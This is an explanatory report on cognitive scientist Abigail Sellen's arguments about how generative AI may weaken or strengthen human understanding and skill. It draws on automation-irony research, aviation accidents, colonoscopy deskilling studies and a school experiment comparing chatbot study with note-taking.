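# Abigail Sellen on how AI affects human thinking

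## Who Abigail Sellen is and what Sellen says about AI and thinking

Abigail Sellen is a cognitive scientist at Microsoft Research in Cambridge, England, who has spent about forty years studying how people use computers and the mistakes they make with them. Sellen's recent work concerns generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images, code or other content on request. Chatbots run on one kind, the large language model, which developers train to produce text. Sellen thinks generative AI could weaken people's understanding, skill and judgement if it does their thinking for them, but could strengthen all three if designers aim for that.

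### Earlier work

Sellen studied psychology and industrial engineering at the University of Toronto, then took a doctorate in cognitive science at the University of California, San Diego, under Don Norman, the psychologist who wrote *The Design of Everyday Things*. Sellen's 1990 thesis, *Mechanisms of Human Error and Human Error Detection*, dealt with how people make mistakes and notice them. Sellen's current views on AI also center on noticing mistakes, in this case those made by the AI.

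In Huizinga and Sellen's *Ideas*, a Microsoft Research podcast from May 2024, Sellen recalled that engineers had designed the San Diego computers for other engineers. One short command could delete all of a person's files. Norman's group thought designers could start from how people act and what they want. This idea was radical at the time, and the field of human-computer interaction grew out of it.

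*The Myth of the Paperless Office* (2001), which Sellen wrote with the sociologist Richard Harper, came out of a stay at Xerox's Cambridge laboratory, where many colleagues believed that paper was about to disappear. Sellen and Harper asked what paper did for the people who used it. Someone who carries a document to a colleague's desk has an excuse to talk, and everyone nearby can see that the work has changed hands. A computer system that moves only the text loses both benefits. Sellen recalls serious problems when air traffic control gave up its paper flight strips and when hospitals first tried to do without paper records. In the podcast, Sellen applied the lesson to AI, saying that people should find out what workers get from doing part of a job before giving it to a machine.

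*Beyond Total Capture*, a 2010 article Sellen wrote with Steve Whittaker, is closer to the subject of this report. It critiques lifelogging, the attempt to use cameras, sensors and software to record everything a person sees and does. Some enthusiasts hoped these records would replace parts of human memory. That would be an extreme case of cognitive offloading, which means handing mental work, such as remembering or composing, to something outside one's head.

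Sellen and Whittaker reviewed the evaluations and found little to support the hope. Pictures from a camera worn round the neck helped people recall their days, but the benefit declined quickly after three months. Lecture recordings did not significantly improve students' grades. When researchers asked people with large digital collections to choose objects at home that held memories for them, less than 2% of the choices were digital. Sellen and Whittaker concluded that designers should focus on helping with what people remember poorly, such as doing something later, and build devices that work with a person's memory instead of trying to replace it.

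According to that article, people choosing between their own memory and a digital record sometimes accepted a less accurate method if it was quick and easy. Searching a lifelog was often slower than remembering, so people didn't use it. But a chatbot answers in seconds, so the same preference would lead people to use it.

Accounts of Sellen's present post differ. Sellen's staff page, Microsoft Research's *Abigail Sellen*, is probably the best guide. It gives the title Vice President and Distinguished Scientist and doesn't mention running the Cambridge laboratory. The Royal Society's *Professor Abigail Sellen FRS* lists the same position, but its biography still says "Deputy Lab Director". In 2017 the ACM, the main professional society for computing, also described Sellen as deputy director of the laboratory, while the podcast introduced Sellen as its director.

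### The argument of the 2024 podcast

The host, Gretchen Huizinga, had invited Sellen to talk about AI, Cognition, and the Economy (AICE), a Microsoft initiative in which researchers from several disciplines study how generative AI affects thinking, work and labour markets. Sellen complained that most research on AI at work measured productivity, meaning how fast people finished a task and how good the output was. Far less of it examined whether people's abilities grew or declined as they used the tools.

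Sellen argues that generative AI changes what people do when they produce a report or a set of slides. Traditionally they composed it themselves, but with generative AI they specify what the machine should produce and then evaluate the result. Sellen adds that many people structure their thoughts by making things. If so, people who no longer do the making may understand the subject less deeply. They may then be worse at evaluating the output, which is one of their two remaining tasks.

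Suppose a hospital manager has to explain why waiting times at a clinic rose last year. Writing unaided, the manager starts to blame a rise in referrals, but looks up the figures and sees that the queue began to grow in the spring, before referrals rose in the autumn. The manager asks what happened in the spring and finds that two consultants had left. Now suppose the manager instead gives the spreadsheet to an AI and asks for a four-page report. The draft blames referrals, in good prose and with a chart, and every number in it is correct. The manager checks the numbers, adjusts the tone and sends it off. A stronger model might have found that the consultants had left and got the explanation right, but the manager might still know less about the clinic than if they had worked it out while writing.

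Overreliance is accepting an AI's output when one should have checked or rejected it. Sellen pointed out that people in aviation have known about this problem for years, which is why airlines put pilots in simulators. Deskilling is losing an ability, or never acquiring it, because a machine does the work. It would happen if the manager worked this way for five years and could no longer write such a report, or if a junior colleague never learned to write one.

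Some of these harms take longer to study than others. A researcher can test in an afternoon whether people understand less of a text they did not write, but it takes years to find out whether years of AI use damage people's judgement. ChatGPT had been public for about eighteen months when Sellen spoke.

A fair objection to the first step of Sellen's argument is that specifying and evaluating are also thinking, and a good editor can learn a subject by critiquing other people's drafts. Her argument therefore depends on how people evaluate in practice. They may lose little if they read an AI's draft as a demanding editor would, but if they skim it, they lose what they would have learned by writing it themselves. Reasoning alone cannot establish which is more common.

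People also have more to evaluate now. Sellen's examples were documents, slide decks, pictures and videos. *Microsoft New Future of Work Report 2025* (Butler, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) cites measurements in which the length of task that AI agents can complete doubled about every seven months. A person who gives one instruction and gets back a day's work has far more to judge and has taken part in less of the work.

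### Children and the calculator

Sellen's longest-range question was what basic skills people who grow up with these systems will need, both to judge the output and to be citizens of the world. Sellen compared this to the arrival of the pocket calculator, when people feared that children would no longer be able to do mathematics, or that schools would no longer need to teach it. Schools still teach it because, according to Sellen, a person with a calculator has to be able to tell whether the answer is roughly right. For example, anyone who knows that 38 times 52 is about 2,000 will notice if an extra digit makes the answer 19,760 instead of 1,976.

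The comparison supports teaching the basics but is little help in deciding what they are. Rounding to the nearest ten is a quick way to check arithmetic, but there is no equivalent for an essay on the causes of a war. A calculator also gives the same answer every time, whereas generative AI, as Sellen said in the same interview, can give different answers to the same request. Sellen did not list the skills children will need and said nobody has the answer yet.

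Sellen returned to the comparison in *The New Calculator* (Simkute, Kewenig and colleagues, 2025), which she co-authored. The study drew on interviews with 26 undergraduates and 11 educators at two British universities, beginning in December 2023. Students used generative AI as a tutor and as an assistant, among other things. University guidelines were unclear and the institutions were preoccupied with plagiarism, so students followed unspoken rules about what was acceptable and decided for themselves when to rely on the tools. Both students and educators voiced concern about skills. These were early impressions from a small group, and the interviews could not measure whether anyone's skills had declined.

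### The case for optimism

Sellen gave the hopes for AI as much weight as the worries. "I don't think AI needs to necessarily de-skill us", Sellen told Huizinga, at least in the skills that people want and need. Colleagues at Microsoft were studying the effects of AI on writing, comprehension and mathematical ability to design systems that help people think more deeply and creatively. Sellen also hoped for personalised tutoring and new tools for people with low literacy.

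Sellen distrusts predictions that robots will take over as much as promises that AI will solve everything, and cited the novelist Helen Fielding's point that nothing is as bad or as good as it seems. Sellen thinks research can influence what companies build as well as forecast which view is closer to the truth, and counted working at Microsoft as an advantage for that reason. For the future of work, Sellen advised building skills instead of undermining them, avoiding too much automation, and leaving people in control.

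As a psychologist in the 1980s, Sellen watched programmers try to write experts' knowledge into machines by hand and thought they were "on a road to nowhere". Sellen did not believe in AI for many years afterwards and did not foresee where deep learning would lead, but now says that what the systems can do is amazing. This history is a good reason to take Sellen's optimism seriously, though it also shows how hard AI's course has been to predict, even for someone who, as a student, knew some of the founders of neural networks.

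Sellen's optimism depends on a condition: "if we design them properly." In the podcast, Sellen described ongoing research but gave no results from it. Sellen also works for a company that sells AI assistants, and customers may prefer a product that saves them effort to one that makes them think. The interview did not cover that conflict.

### The claim about the brain

Sellen treated most of the worries as open questions, including whether people would understand less, judge worse or rely too much on their assistants. These questions were still open a year later, when Tankelevitch, Glassman and colleagues (2025) asked in *Understanding, Protecting, and Augmenting Human Cognition with Generative AI* how human cognition will change and which theories and measures could be used to find out. Sellen did not co-write that paper.

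Sellen did state as fact that many people think by making, that pilots who rely on autopilot forget key skills, and that new technologies change the brain. Sellen seems to have named the wrong researcher for the last claim.

Sellen credited Susan Greenfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, with finding that "all the studies" showed reading online was raising people's visual-spatial skills and lowering their capacity for deep processing, mindful knowledge acquisition, critical thinking and reflection. That list follows, almost word for word and in the same order, the conclusion of a review in *Science* by Patricia Greenfield, a psychologist at the University of California, Los Angeles. In *Technology and Informal Education* (2009), she wrote that visual media seem to weaken "deep processing: mindful knowledge acquisition, inductive analysis, critical thinking, imagination, and reflection". Sellen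 was speaking off the cuff, and the shared surname makes the slip easy to understand.

The review is three pages long and covers television, video games and the internet. Some of its evidence is experimental. In one study, students randomly assigned to close their laptops during a lecture remembered more of it in a surprise quiz than students who kept them open. In another, students recalled fewer facts from television news when headlines and sports scores ran along the bottom of the screen. Playing a shooting game for two hours improved scores on a multitasking test. Other evidence is only correlational. For example, students who read more outside class had better critical thinking skills, but this could equally mean that better thinkers read more.

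The review gives decent evidence that distraction harms learning and that action games train some visual skills. It does not show a decline in deep thinking over time, report any brain measurements, or test online reading against reading on paper. Patricia Greenfield mainly contrasts reading, which she credits with fostering reflection, with television and games.

Even if Sellen's attribution is correct, the claim is still poorly supported. In a *British Medical Journal* editorial, *The debate over digital technology and young people*, Bell, Bishop and Przybylski (2015) criticised Susan Greenfield for promoting the idea that the internet and computer games can harm the brain. Bell's Mind Hacks blog post about the editorial, *digital tech the bmj and the baroness* (2015), repeats the complaint that Greenfield had not published these claims in the peer-reviewed literature, despite repeated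 calls to do so. Greenfield rejected the criticism and said that evidence for the concern was growing. Her book *Mind Change* does cite brain research, but the examples Davies (2016) highlights in a review concern video games, including abnormal white matter in adolescents addicted to them. Those examples are only distantly related to office workers reading web pages, and even less related to people using generative AI.

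Sellen's main argument does not depend on this claim, because none of the steps from making to understanding to judging involves changes in the brain. Without the claim, though, the podcast has no sound research finding on how digital technology affects thinking.

### Since 2024

Sellen's later publications pursue the same questions, with no sign of a change of mind. Sellen co-wrote the only paper on the AICE initiative's list of publications, *Effects of LLM Use and Note-Taking On Reading Comprehension and Memory* (Kreijkes, Kewenig and colleagues, 2025), which reports a school experiment. Sellen was also one of eleven editors of the report by Butler and colleagues, which discusses whether designers can build AI that makes the people who work with it smarter. Allwork.Space's *Workers Gain Hours With AI But Risk Losing Skills* (January 2026) summed up that report partly as a warning that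 overreliance erodes judgement. That wording is the news site's, and the report presents the views of dozens of contributors, so neither the article nor the report is good evidence of Sellen's own conclusions.

Other people now lead much of Microsoft's work on the subject. Jake Hofman, a researcher in New York, said on a later episode of Microsoft Research's *Ideas* that he and Richard Banks lead a company-wide effort called Thinking and Learning with AI. Sellen's own focus, according to her Microsoft Research page, is tools that let ordinary users find out where a piece of digital content came from, what has happened to it since, and whether they can trust it.

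## The argument from aviation

Sellen mentioned pilots and simulators only in passing in the podcast. She makes the full argument in *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot* (2024), an opinion piece in *Communications of the ACM* written with Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer. Sellen and Horvitz think people who work with AI face problems that pilots and plant operators faced decades ago, when machines took over much of their work. They draw much of their account from a five-page paper published in 1983.

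### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, asked what people still have to do after engineers automate a process. She wrote mainly about industrial plants and took some examples from flight decks. Designers tended to see operators as unreliable and tried to replace them, but they couldn't automate everything. Operators were left with the remaining tasks, usually watching the automatic system and taking over when it failed.

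Taking over is hard because skill fades without use. An experienced operator adjusts a process in a few moves, while a beginner overcorrects and the output swings around the target. After years of watching a screen, the expert may handle the controls like a beginner, and has to take over when something has already gone wrong. Knowledge fades too, and people acquire it only by using it. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have.

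Watching is also hard, because engineers install a computer to make better decisions than the operator, then ask the operator to check those decisions. The operator can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable, and Bainbridge called checking them "an impossible task". Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, because they rarely get to practise.

### Four problems for the co-pilot

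Sellen and Horvitz use "co-pilot" to mean an AI that assists under a person's direction. It can hold a conversation, has skills that complement the person's, and can watch the situation or take over tasks when needed. The person is the pilot, who makes the critical decisions and bears the responsibility. Microsoft also sells AI assistants under the name Copilot.

Sellen and Horvitz's first worry is about vigilance. They fear that AI will turn more jobs into monitoring, and that people will miss the moment when they should step in. In a 1950 experiment, even highly motivated people watching for rare events could not keep up their attention for much more than half an hour. Jobs that consist mostly of monitoring are also stressful. Some plants made operators keep a log to hold their attention, but Bainbridge noted that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The comparison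 with AI is loose for someone reading a single draft, who has something to read and can set the pace, but it fits better for someone who approves dozens of outputs a day and rarely finds a mistake.

An accident in February 1985 clearly shows the problem of taking back control. China Airlines Flight 006, a Boeing 747 carrying 274 people, was cruising on autopilot at 41,000 feet when the outer engine on its right wing lost power. *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986), by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates air accidents, describes what followed. A dead engine on one side pulls the nose round. Pilots normally correct this with the rudder, which this autopilot could not move. The captain left the autopilot on while the crew tried to restart the engine, and the aircraft slowed down. When he switched it off to lower the nose by hand, the aircraft, already banking right, rolled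 further and fell into cloud. All three attitude indicators, which show how an aircraft is tilted, gave matching readings, but the first officer concluded that his and the captain's had malfunctioned. The captain regained control at about 9,500 feet, after the aircraft came out of the cloud and he saw the horizon. Two people suffered serious injuries.

The NTSB gave the probable cause as the captain's preoccupation with the engine and failure to watch the flight instruments. It listed over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor. This was partly ordinary distraction, but it also fits a warning Bainbridge had given two years earlier, that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by compensating for it until the problem is beyond control.

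Sellen and Horvitz conclude that people who have been out of the loop don't know enough about the situation to act well when they have to. The hospital manager who let an AI write the report on waiting times would be in this position if the board asked why the queue had started to grow in the spring.

Sellen and Horvitz's concern about deskilling follows from Bainbridge's point about practice. Airlines put faults into simulator sessions so that pilots keep practising manual flying and diagnosis. Sellen and Horvitz say we understand very little about how offloading parts of a job to AI will affect the skills that job needs. They suspect that people may gain only a shallow understanding of subjects where AI does the work, but accept that this may not matter for some tasks.

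Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's output without questioning it. When autopilots were new, accident analyses found that some pilots accepted whatever the autopilot did, and others failed to act unless it alerted them. Sellen and Horvitz also cite the 1977 Tenerife disaster, in which junior crew were reluctant to challenge the KLM captain. The crew in the supporting role were too obedient, which fits poorly with a metaphor whose co-pilot is "subservient to direction from the pilot". A good AI co-pilot would have to object when its user is wrong.

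### What they advise designers to do

Sellen and Horvitz want people to keep doing part of the work, because they learn what a system can do by working with it. They also suggest reversing the roles in some tasks, so that the person does the work and the AI monitors it for mistakes, as a spelling checker does. Some specialists proposed this for the cockpit when autopilots were new. It makes sense if people are bad at vigilance, since a machine can monitor continuously without getting distracted.

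Another idea is to design AI as a coach that teaches people skills they keep when it is switched off. Sellen and Horvitz also want systems to show calibrated confidence. If a system gives 80% confidence to each of a hundred statements, about eighty should be true. A reader could then concentrate on the doubtful passages of a long report instead of skimming it all. This only works if the calibration is good, because readers would have no warning of a confident error. They also recommend showing new users examples of wrong output, so that users have the right level of trust from the start.

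Sellen and Horvitz concede that human oversight does not always lead to better results, and cite research showing that machines can predict and diagnose more accurately than people. They still want a person in charge, so that someone is accountable for checking the sources and thinking through the consequences. The need for accountability is a reason to make someone responsible, but it doesn't show that the decisions will be better. As AI improves, people who overrule it will more often make the result worse. Holding them accountable may also be unfair, since Sellen and Horvitz note that people tend to take the blame for badly designed systems.

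### From the cockpit to the office

Two papers that Sellen co-wrote apply these ideas to everyday work with generative AI. *Ironies of Generative AI* (Simkute, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2024) reviews user studies, mostly of programmers, and finds the same problems Bainbridge described. Users had moved from producing work to evaluating it. They also had to write prompts and adapt the output, and the tools' suggestions interrupted their thinking. The tools made easy tasks easier and hard tasks harder, much as autopilots reduced pilots' workload in level flight but increased it during landing, when pilots also had to reprogram the system.

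In one of those studies, programmers using GitHub Copilot, an AI that suggests code, failed to finish their tasks more often than programmers using ordinary autocomplete. When they did finish, they were no faster. Another study found that copywriters produced worse work when the AI wrote most of the text than when it only gave them feedback. AI has become far better at programming since then, so the failed tasks are weak evidence about current tools. But one programmer complained of a problem that would remain even if the AI wrote better code. An error was hard to spot in generated code, which the programmer understood less well than code they had written themselves.

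*The Metacognitive Demands and Opportunities of Generative AI* (Tankelevitch, Scott and colleagues, 2024) explains why evaluating is so demanding. Metacognition means monitoring and directing one's own thinking, including judging how sure to be. The paper compares using generative AI to managing a team, where the manager has to know what to ask for, judge the results, and decide which jobs to hand over.

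Someone writing an email to a senior colleague about a project would adopt the right tone without thinking about it. To have an AI write it, they have to notice that tone matters and say so in the prompt, and decide whether the email should just report progress or also ask for feedback. They may also need to split the job into steps, such as combining their notes and then cutting the result to two paragraphs.

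A fluent draft then arrives in seconds, and users have to judge it, which means knowing how far to trust their own judgement. In earlier experiments, people rated answers as more likely to be correct because the answers appeared faster. Tankelevitch and colleagues suggest that the speed of generative AI could mislead people in the same way, but they had no direct test of this. If the draft is poor, users must also work out whether the prompt was unclear, the model is bad at such emails, or another attempt would be better.

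Confidence may also affect whether someone delegates the email in the first place. Studies of reminders and information search find that people offload more when they have less confidence in themselves, even after researchers control for people's actual performance. A good writer who lacks confidence might therefore hand over emails they would have written well.

Both papers draw mostly on other people's studies, which don't all agree. For example, Tankelevitch and colleagues cite a study that found no overreliance among beginners learning to program with generative AI.

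### How far the comparison holds

Airlines select their pilots, regulators license them, and pilots train in simulators throughout their careers. Nobody does this for office workers who use AI. Tankelevitch and colleagues similarly argue that designers of earlier automation worked within specific settings, whereas generative AI reaches people with widely differing expertise and training, who must decide for themselves when to use it. If even trained crews over-rely on an autopilot, untrained users may well do worse. Employers could provide practice like that in a simulator, for instance by having staff write some reports without AI or find errors planted in a draft.

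On the other hand, office workers usually have more time. Bainbridge thought people were impressive problem solvers when unhurried but much less effective under time pressure. A manager who doubts a report can put it aside until the next day, which the captain of Flight 006 couldn't do. The takeover problem is therefore milder in most offices. But a plane out of control is hard to miss, while a wrong explanation of last year's waiting times could go unnoticed for years. Aviation is probably a better guide to how people stop checking and lose skills than to how they handle emergencies.

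### Evidence from colonoscopy

Medicine offers a more recent test, with trained professionals and modern AI. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to spot polyps, which are growths in the bowel. The centres then used the AI on some days and not on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before it arrived and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after. The drop of 6 percentage points was statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points. All 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

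Marcin Romańczyk told Rogelberg (2025), a reporter at *Fortune*, that the result was a surprise, and suggested that overreliance on AI was part of the cause. But the researchers did not assign doctors at random to work with or without AI, so other changes could explain the drop. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Budzyń and colleagues still found a drop after adjusting for patients' age and sex, but they could not adjust for everything. With the AI switched on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, also below the earlier 28.4%. Either worse performance by the doctors or a change in the patients could explain that difference.

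The drop was also uneven. The rate fell by 15.1 points among the five women and by 2.9 among the fourteen men, which could be chance. Rates fell most at the centres where they had started highest, as one would expect if those starting rates had been high partly by luck.

Even if AI caused the decline, "deskilling" may be the wrong word. The doctors averaged 27.6 years' experience, and Budzyń and colleagues thought the doctors' skills were unlikely to change much in a few months. They guessed that doctors who got used to AI became less motivated and focused when working without it. That sounds more like Bainbridge's monitoring problem than lost ability.

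A later trial supports this reading. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. For experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before AI and 27.2% after its removal, a difference that chance could easily explain. For inexperienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. After adjustment, the last figure did not differ significantly from the first. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, so the effect seen in Poland may be temporary.

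The Norwegian trial makes a lasting drop as large as the Polish one unlikely among experienced doctors, but it can't rule out a smaller one. It is weaker evidence about the inexperienced group, who had many months to improve anyway, and some of whom did few examinations in the last phase. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, took a study by Okumura and colleagues as reassuring because detection without AI held steady. That study lasted three years, so improvement over time could have hidden a loss of skill there too. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a narrative review of AI and clinical reasoning, found only one study, the Polish one, with direct evidence on whether clinicians lose skill after using AI.

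These systems draw attention to spots on a screen, which is very different from writing a report for someone. The colonoscopy results make it plausible that experts who are used to having AI do worse without it. They provide little evidence that AI permanently reduces skill, and none about its effect on understanding.

### The objection to co-pilots

The computer scientist Mark Weiser criticized the idea of a computer co-pilot in *Does Ubiquitous Computing Need Interface Agents?* (1992). His example was helping a pilot avoid a collision. A computer co-pilot would warn the pilot and say which way to turn. Weiser instead wanted a cockpit that kept the pilot aware of the surrounding airspace all the time, so that flying into another aircraft would be as unlikely as walking into a wall. He thought the best computers were ones people hardly notice, like their own eyes and hands.

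In *Enough AI copilots! We need AI HUDs*, Geoffrey Litt (2025) revived the argument and applied it to today's AI. A HUD, or head-up display, projects flight information onto a transparent screen in front of the pilot. Litt's everyday example is the spell checker, which underlines mistakes without any conversation. He also had an AI build a display of how his program was running, instead of asking it to fix a bug. The display helped him understand the program and notice other problems. Litt still thinks an assistant may suit routine, predictable work, and Weiser admitted that agents were better for some jobs, such as filtering information.

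Sellen and Horvitz's article partly answers Weiser, though it doesn't address him directly. They also use the spelling checker, as an example of AI that monitors people, so they would welcome many of the tools Litt wants. Their metaphor is mainly about who is in charge, which a display doesn't settle. But they still present AI as a partner to talk to, which encourages people to hand over the work. Litt's display looks like a better model for addressing Sellen's own worry that people understand less when they stop making things. Bainbridge foresaw a possible weakness in it, however, when she wondered how much operators would learn about a process if a display presented it so well that they never had to think.

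Some critics of AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, also admire Weiser's slides. Sloan (2025), in *Eyeballs, not assistants*, wrote that one page of them gave a clearer view of the world than every pitch for an agent. Sellen and Horvitz wrote with assistants in mind, and some of their advice fits the agents of 2026 badly. People can't learn what an agent can do through constant interaction if it works for hours without them. Following every step would use up the time it saves, so they judge the finished result, which is close to Bainbridge's impossible task. Sellen and Horvitz do accept automation without detailed oversight when people understand the AI's behaviour well, the stakes are low, and users can guide it. That might cover an agent that sorts holiday photos, but not one that rewrites a payroll system. When a person must check a computer's decisions, Bainbridge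 recommended that the computer use methods the person can follow and work at a speed they can keep up with, even if this is less efficient. A payroll agent designed that way would stop for approval before any step that could leave people unpaid, and the job would take longer.

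## What a school experiment and a survey of workers found

If Sellen is right that people learn by making things, pupils who use an AI instead of making something themselves should understand and remember less. Kreijkes and colleagues, twelve researchers from Microsoft and Cambridge University Press & Assessment, tested a version of this idea in an experiment at seven English secondary schools between March and July 2024. They compared studying with a chatbot to taking notes, which is a way of making something out of a text. Sellen helped to plan and supervise the study, while others collected and analysed the data.

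### How the school experiment worked

The researchers recruited 405 pupils aged 14 to 15 and analysed results from 344. More than half of the other 61 had missed the second session.

Each pupil read two history passages of about 385 words, one on apartheid in South Africa and one on the Cuban missile crisis, with 10 to 15 minutes for each. Every pupil studied one passage with a chatbot. For the other, 184 pupils took notes without the chatbot, while 160 took notes and used the chatbot. Pupils also received instructions on active reading, such as looking for key ideas and making connections.

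The pupils did not know a test was coming. Three days later they answered 22 questions on each passage. Most tested retention of facts stated in the text. Three tested comprehension by asking pupils to connect ideas or work out something the text only implied. One open question tested free recall, meaning what pupils could remember without hints. The people who marked the written answers did not know which method a pupil had used.

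Every pupil studied one passage with the chatbot alone and another passage a different way, so the researchers could compare each pupil's two scores. 14-year-olds vary widely in reading and memory, and retention scores had a standard deviation of about 4 points out of 20, twice the effect of taking notes. If one class had used the chatbot and another had taken notes, a few more strong readers in either class could have created or hidden a difference. Comparing scores from the same pupil avoids this problem, but it doesn't account for differences between the passages, and the factual questions on South Africa were harder. The researchers therefore randomised which passage went with which method and adjusted for the passage in their analysis.

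### Results

Pupils did best with notes. The table gives the gain over the chatbot alone, with the 95% confidence interval in brackets.

| Test | Notes | Notes plus chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Retention (out of 20) | +1.92 (1.42 to 2.42), d = 0.44 | +0.57 (0.03 to 1.11), d = 0.13 |
| Comprehension (out of 12) | +0.95 (0.62 to 1.28), d = 0.38 | +0.35 (0.00 to 0.70), d = 0.14 |
| Free recall (out of 50) | +1.02 (0.18 to 1.86), d = 0.21 | −0.08 (−0.98 to 0.81), d = −0.02 |

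Cohen's d measures the size of a difference in a way that doesn't depend on the length of the test. Here it is the average gap between a pupil's two scores, divided by the standard deviation of those gaps. If the gaps follow a bell curve, a d of 0.44 means that about two pupils in three remembered more facts from the passage they took notes on, and a d of 0.13 means that about 55 in 100 did better with notes plus chatbot than with the chatbot alone.

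Students generally didn't remember a great deal. In the group that compared the chatbot with notes, the average retention score was 8.8 out of 20 with the chatbot and 10.8 with notes.

Even so, 42.0% of the pupils who tried both preferred the chatbot, 26.9% preferred notes, and the rest had no preference or were unsure. The paper's abstract describes those who preferred the chatbot as "most students", but they were only the largest group. Pupils enjoyed the chatbot more and found it easier. They also rated it as more helpful for understanding and learning the text, although they learned more from notes. This failure of metacognition is worrying because pupils who choose their own study methods will tend to choose the one that feels helpful.

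Of the pupils who compared the chatbot alone with the chatbot plus notes, 50.5% preferred the combination and 16.2% preferred the chatbot alone. The most common reason pupils gave for preferring the chatbot alone was that it did the work for them.

### Why notes may have worked better

Few pupils seem to have used the chatbot to avoid thinking about the topic. The researchers sorted all 4,929 prompts by type, with help from another AI model. Pupils used the largest group, 2,265 prompts, to ask for more information or a deeper explanation, for example why America was afraid of communism. They used another 749 to ask for summaries or key points, and 615 to ask what a word or sentence meant. About a tenth of the prompts were off topic. Pupils used only six to question whether the chatbot could be trusted.

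In *How note-taking and AI reading aids could work together to support learning*, Hofman, one of the researchers, points out that the test covered only the passages. A pupil who asked for Mandela's life story may have learned something that earned no marks. This is a fair point, and a broader test might have narrowed the gap. But the researchers had asked pupils to learn the passage, and questions about the background may have distracted some pupils from it. The study can't confirm this because the researchers did not link the kinds of prompts pupils wrote to their test scores.

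A simpler explanation is that taking notes forces a reader to choose what matters and put it into words, while asking a chatbot a question does not. Pupils reported less effort with the chatbot than with notes. They also spent an average of 48 seconds less on the passage, but the researchers found the same effects after adjusting for time.

Copying may explain why notes helped so little when the chatbot was also available. For about a quarter of the pupils who had both, more than 70% of the three-word sequences in their notes came from the chatbot's output. For 16%, more than 90% did. These pupils did little of the work of writing their notes. Kreijkes and colleagues suggest stopping pupils from pasting text, or having them talk to the chatbot first and take notes afterwards without it, but they have not yet tested either idea.

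### Limits of the experiment

The experiment's most serious gap is that it had no group of pupils who only read the passage. It shows that notes worked better than the chatbot, but not whether the chatbot helped or harmed pupils compared with reading alone. Kreijkes and colleagues left out a reading-only group because they had too few pupils and did not want to tire them. They expected almost any activity to work better than passive reading. The chatbot may therefore have helped pupils, but less than notes did.

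The evidence for combining notes with a chatbot is weak. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if there were no real effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when it is below 0.05. The p-values for the combination were 0.040 for retention and 0.048 for comprehension. Even a mild correction for testing two outcomes would halve the threshold to 0.025, and neither result would pass. The results for notes alone on those two tests would pass, with p-values below 0.001.

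No pupil tried both notes alone and notes plus chatbot, so the comparison between them is indirect. The researchers compared each method's advantage over the chatbot alone within its own group of pupils. Notes alone had the larger advantage, by 1.35 points on retention and 0.59 on comprehension. The two groups scored very similarly with the chatbot alone (8.83 and 8.95 on retention), which makes the comparison more believable. The researchers still advise caution, since using notes for one passage could have changed how pupils used the chatbot on the other.

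Hofman argues that chatbots and notes could complement each other, and pupils liked the combination. But judging by the test scores, adding a chatbot to notes seems to hurt more than it helps. The paper discloses that Microsoft develops AI and that Cambridge University Press & Assessment uses it in its products, so a reader might be wary of the optimistic advice. Those interests also make the main result more credible, because it was unfavorable to the chatbot.

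The chatbot ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model that was no longer the best available in 2024 and is far behind the models of 2026. A better model would give better answers, though pupils wouldn't necessarily think harder about them. It might help more if pupils found the text difficult or if it quizzed them, which hardly any of them asked it to do. Pupils were also more used to taking notes than to studying with a chatbot.

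Pupils used each method for a single session of up to 15 minutes. Four of the seven schools were grammar or independent schools, and only 5.5% of the pupils received free school meals. Hofman adds that these pupils worked under supervision with nothing else to do, and that pupils rushing through homework might behave differently. They would probably copy more.

The result supports Sellen's argument, but only indirectly. Pupils who made something learned more than pupils who only asked a chatbot questions. But the chatbot pupils still had to read the passage, and nobody asked them to produce anything. Sellen worries mainly about people who have an AI write the whole report, which this experiment did not test.

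### The survey of 319 workers

In a better-known study, *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. The workers described 936 tasks, such as writing a client's specification or looking up the law for a case. Sellen did not co-write the study, though most of its authors work at the same Microsoft laboratory.

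The researchers measured critical thinking in two ways. They gave workers examples of it, such as checking the tone of an email, and asked whether they had done any on the task. Workers said yes for 555 of the 936 tasks, or 59%. Workers also rated six mental activities, from recalling facts to evaluating ideas, on a five-point scale from "much less effort" to "much more effort" than without AI.

In most ratings, workers reported less effort when using AI. The share ranged from 79% for comprehension, which includes summarising and organising ideas, to 55% for evaluation. Workers also reported more effort most often for evaluation, in 16% of cases. This fits Sellen's account of people moving from composing to specifying and evaluating. One nurse, for example, checked a leaflet ChatGPT had written for newly diagnosed diabetics against the hospital's guidelines. Other workers explained why they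 did not check. One sales worker had a daily quota to meet and used AI to save time, so had little time to think about the result.

For each task, workers rated their confidence in the AI and in their own ability on five-point scales. Each extra point of confidence in the AI was associated with about half the odds of reporting critical thinking (a coefficient of −0.69 in log odds), while each extra point of self-confidence was associated with odds about 30% higher (0.26). In the model, if a worker has a 50% chance of reporting critical thinking on a task, a similar worker one point more confident in the AI has about a 33% chance, and one with a point more self-confidence has about a 57% chance.

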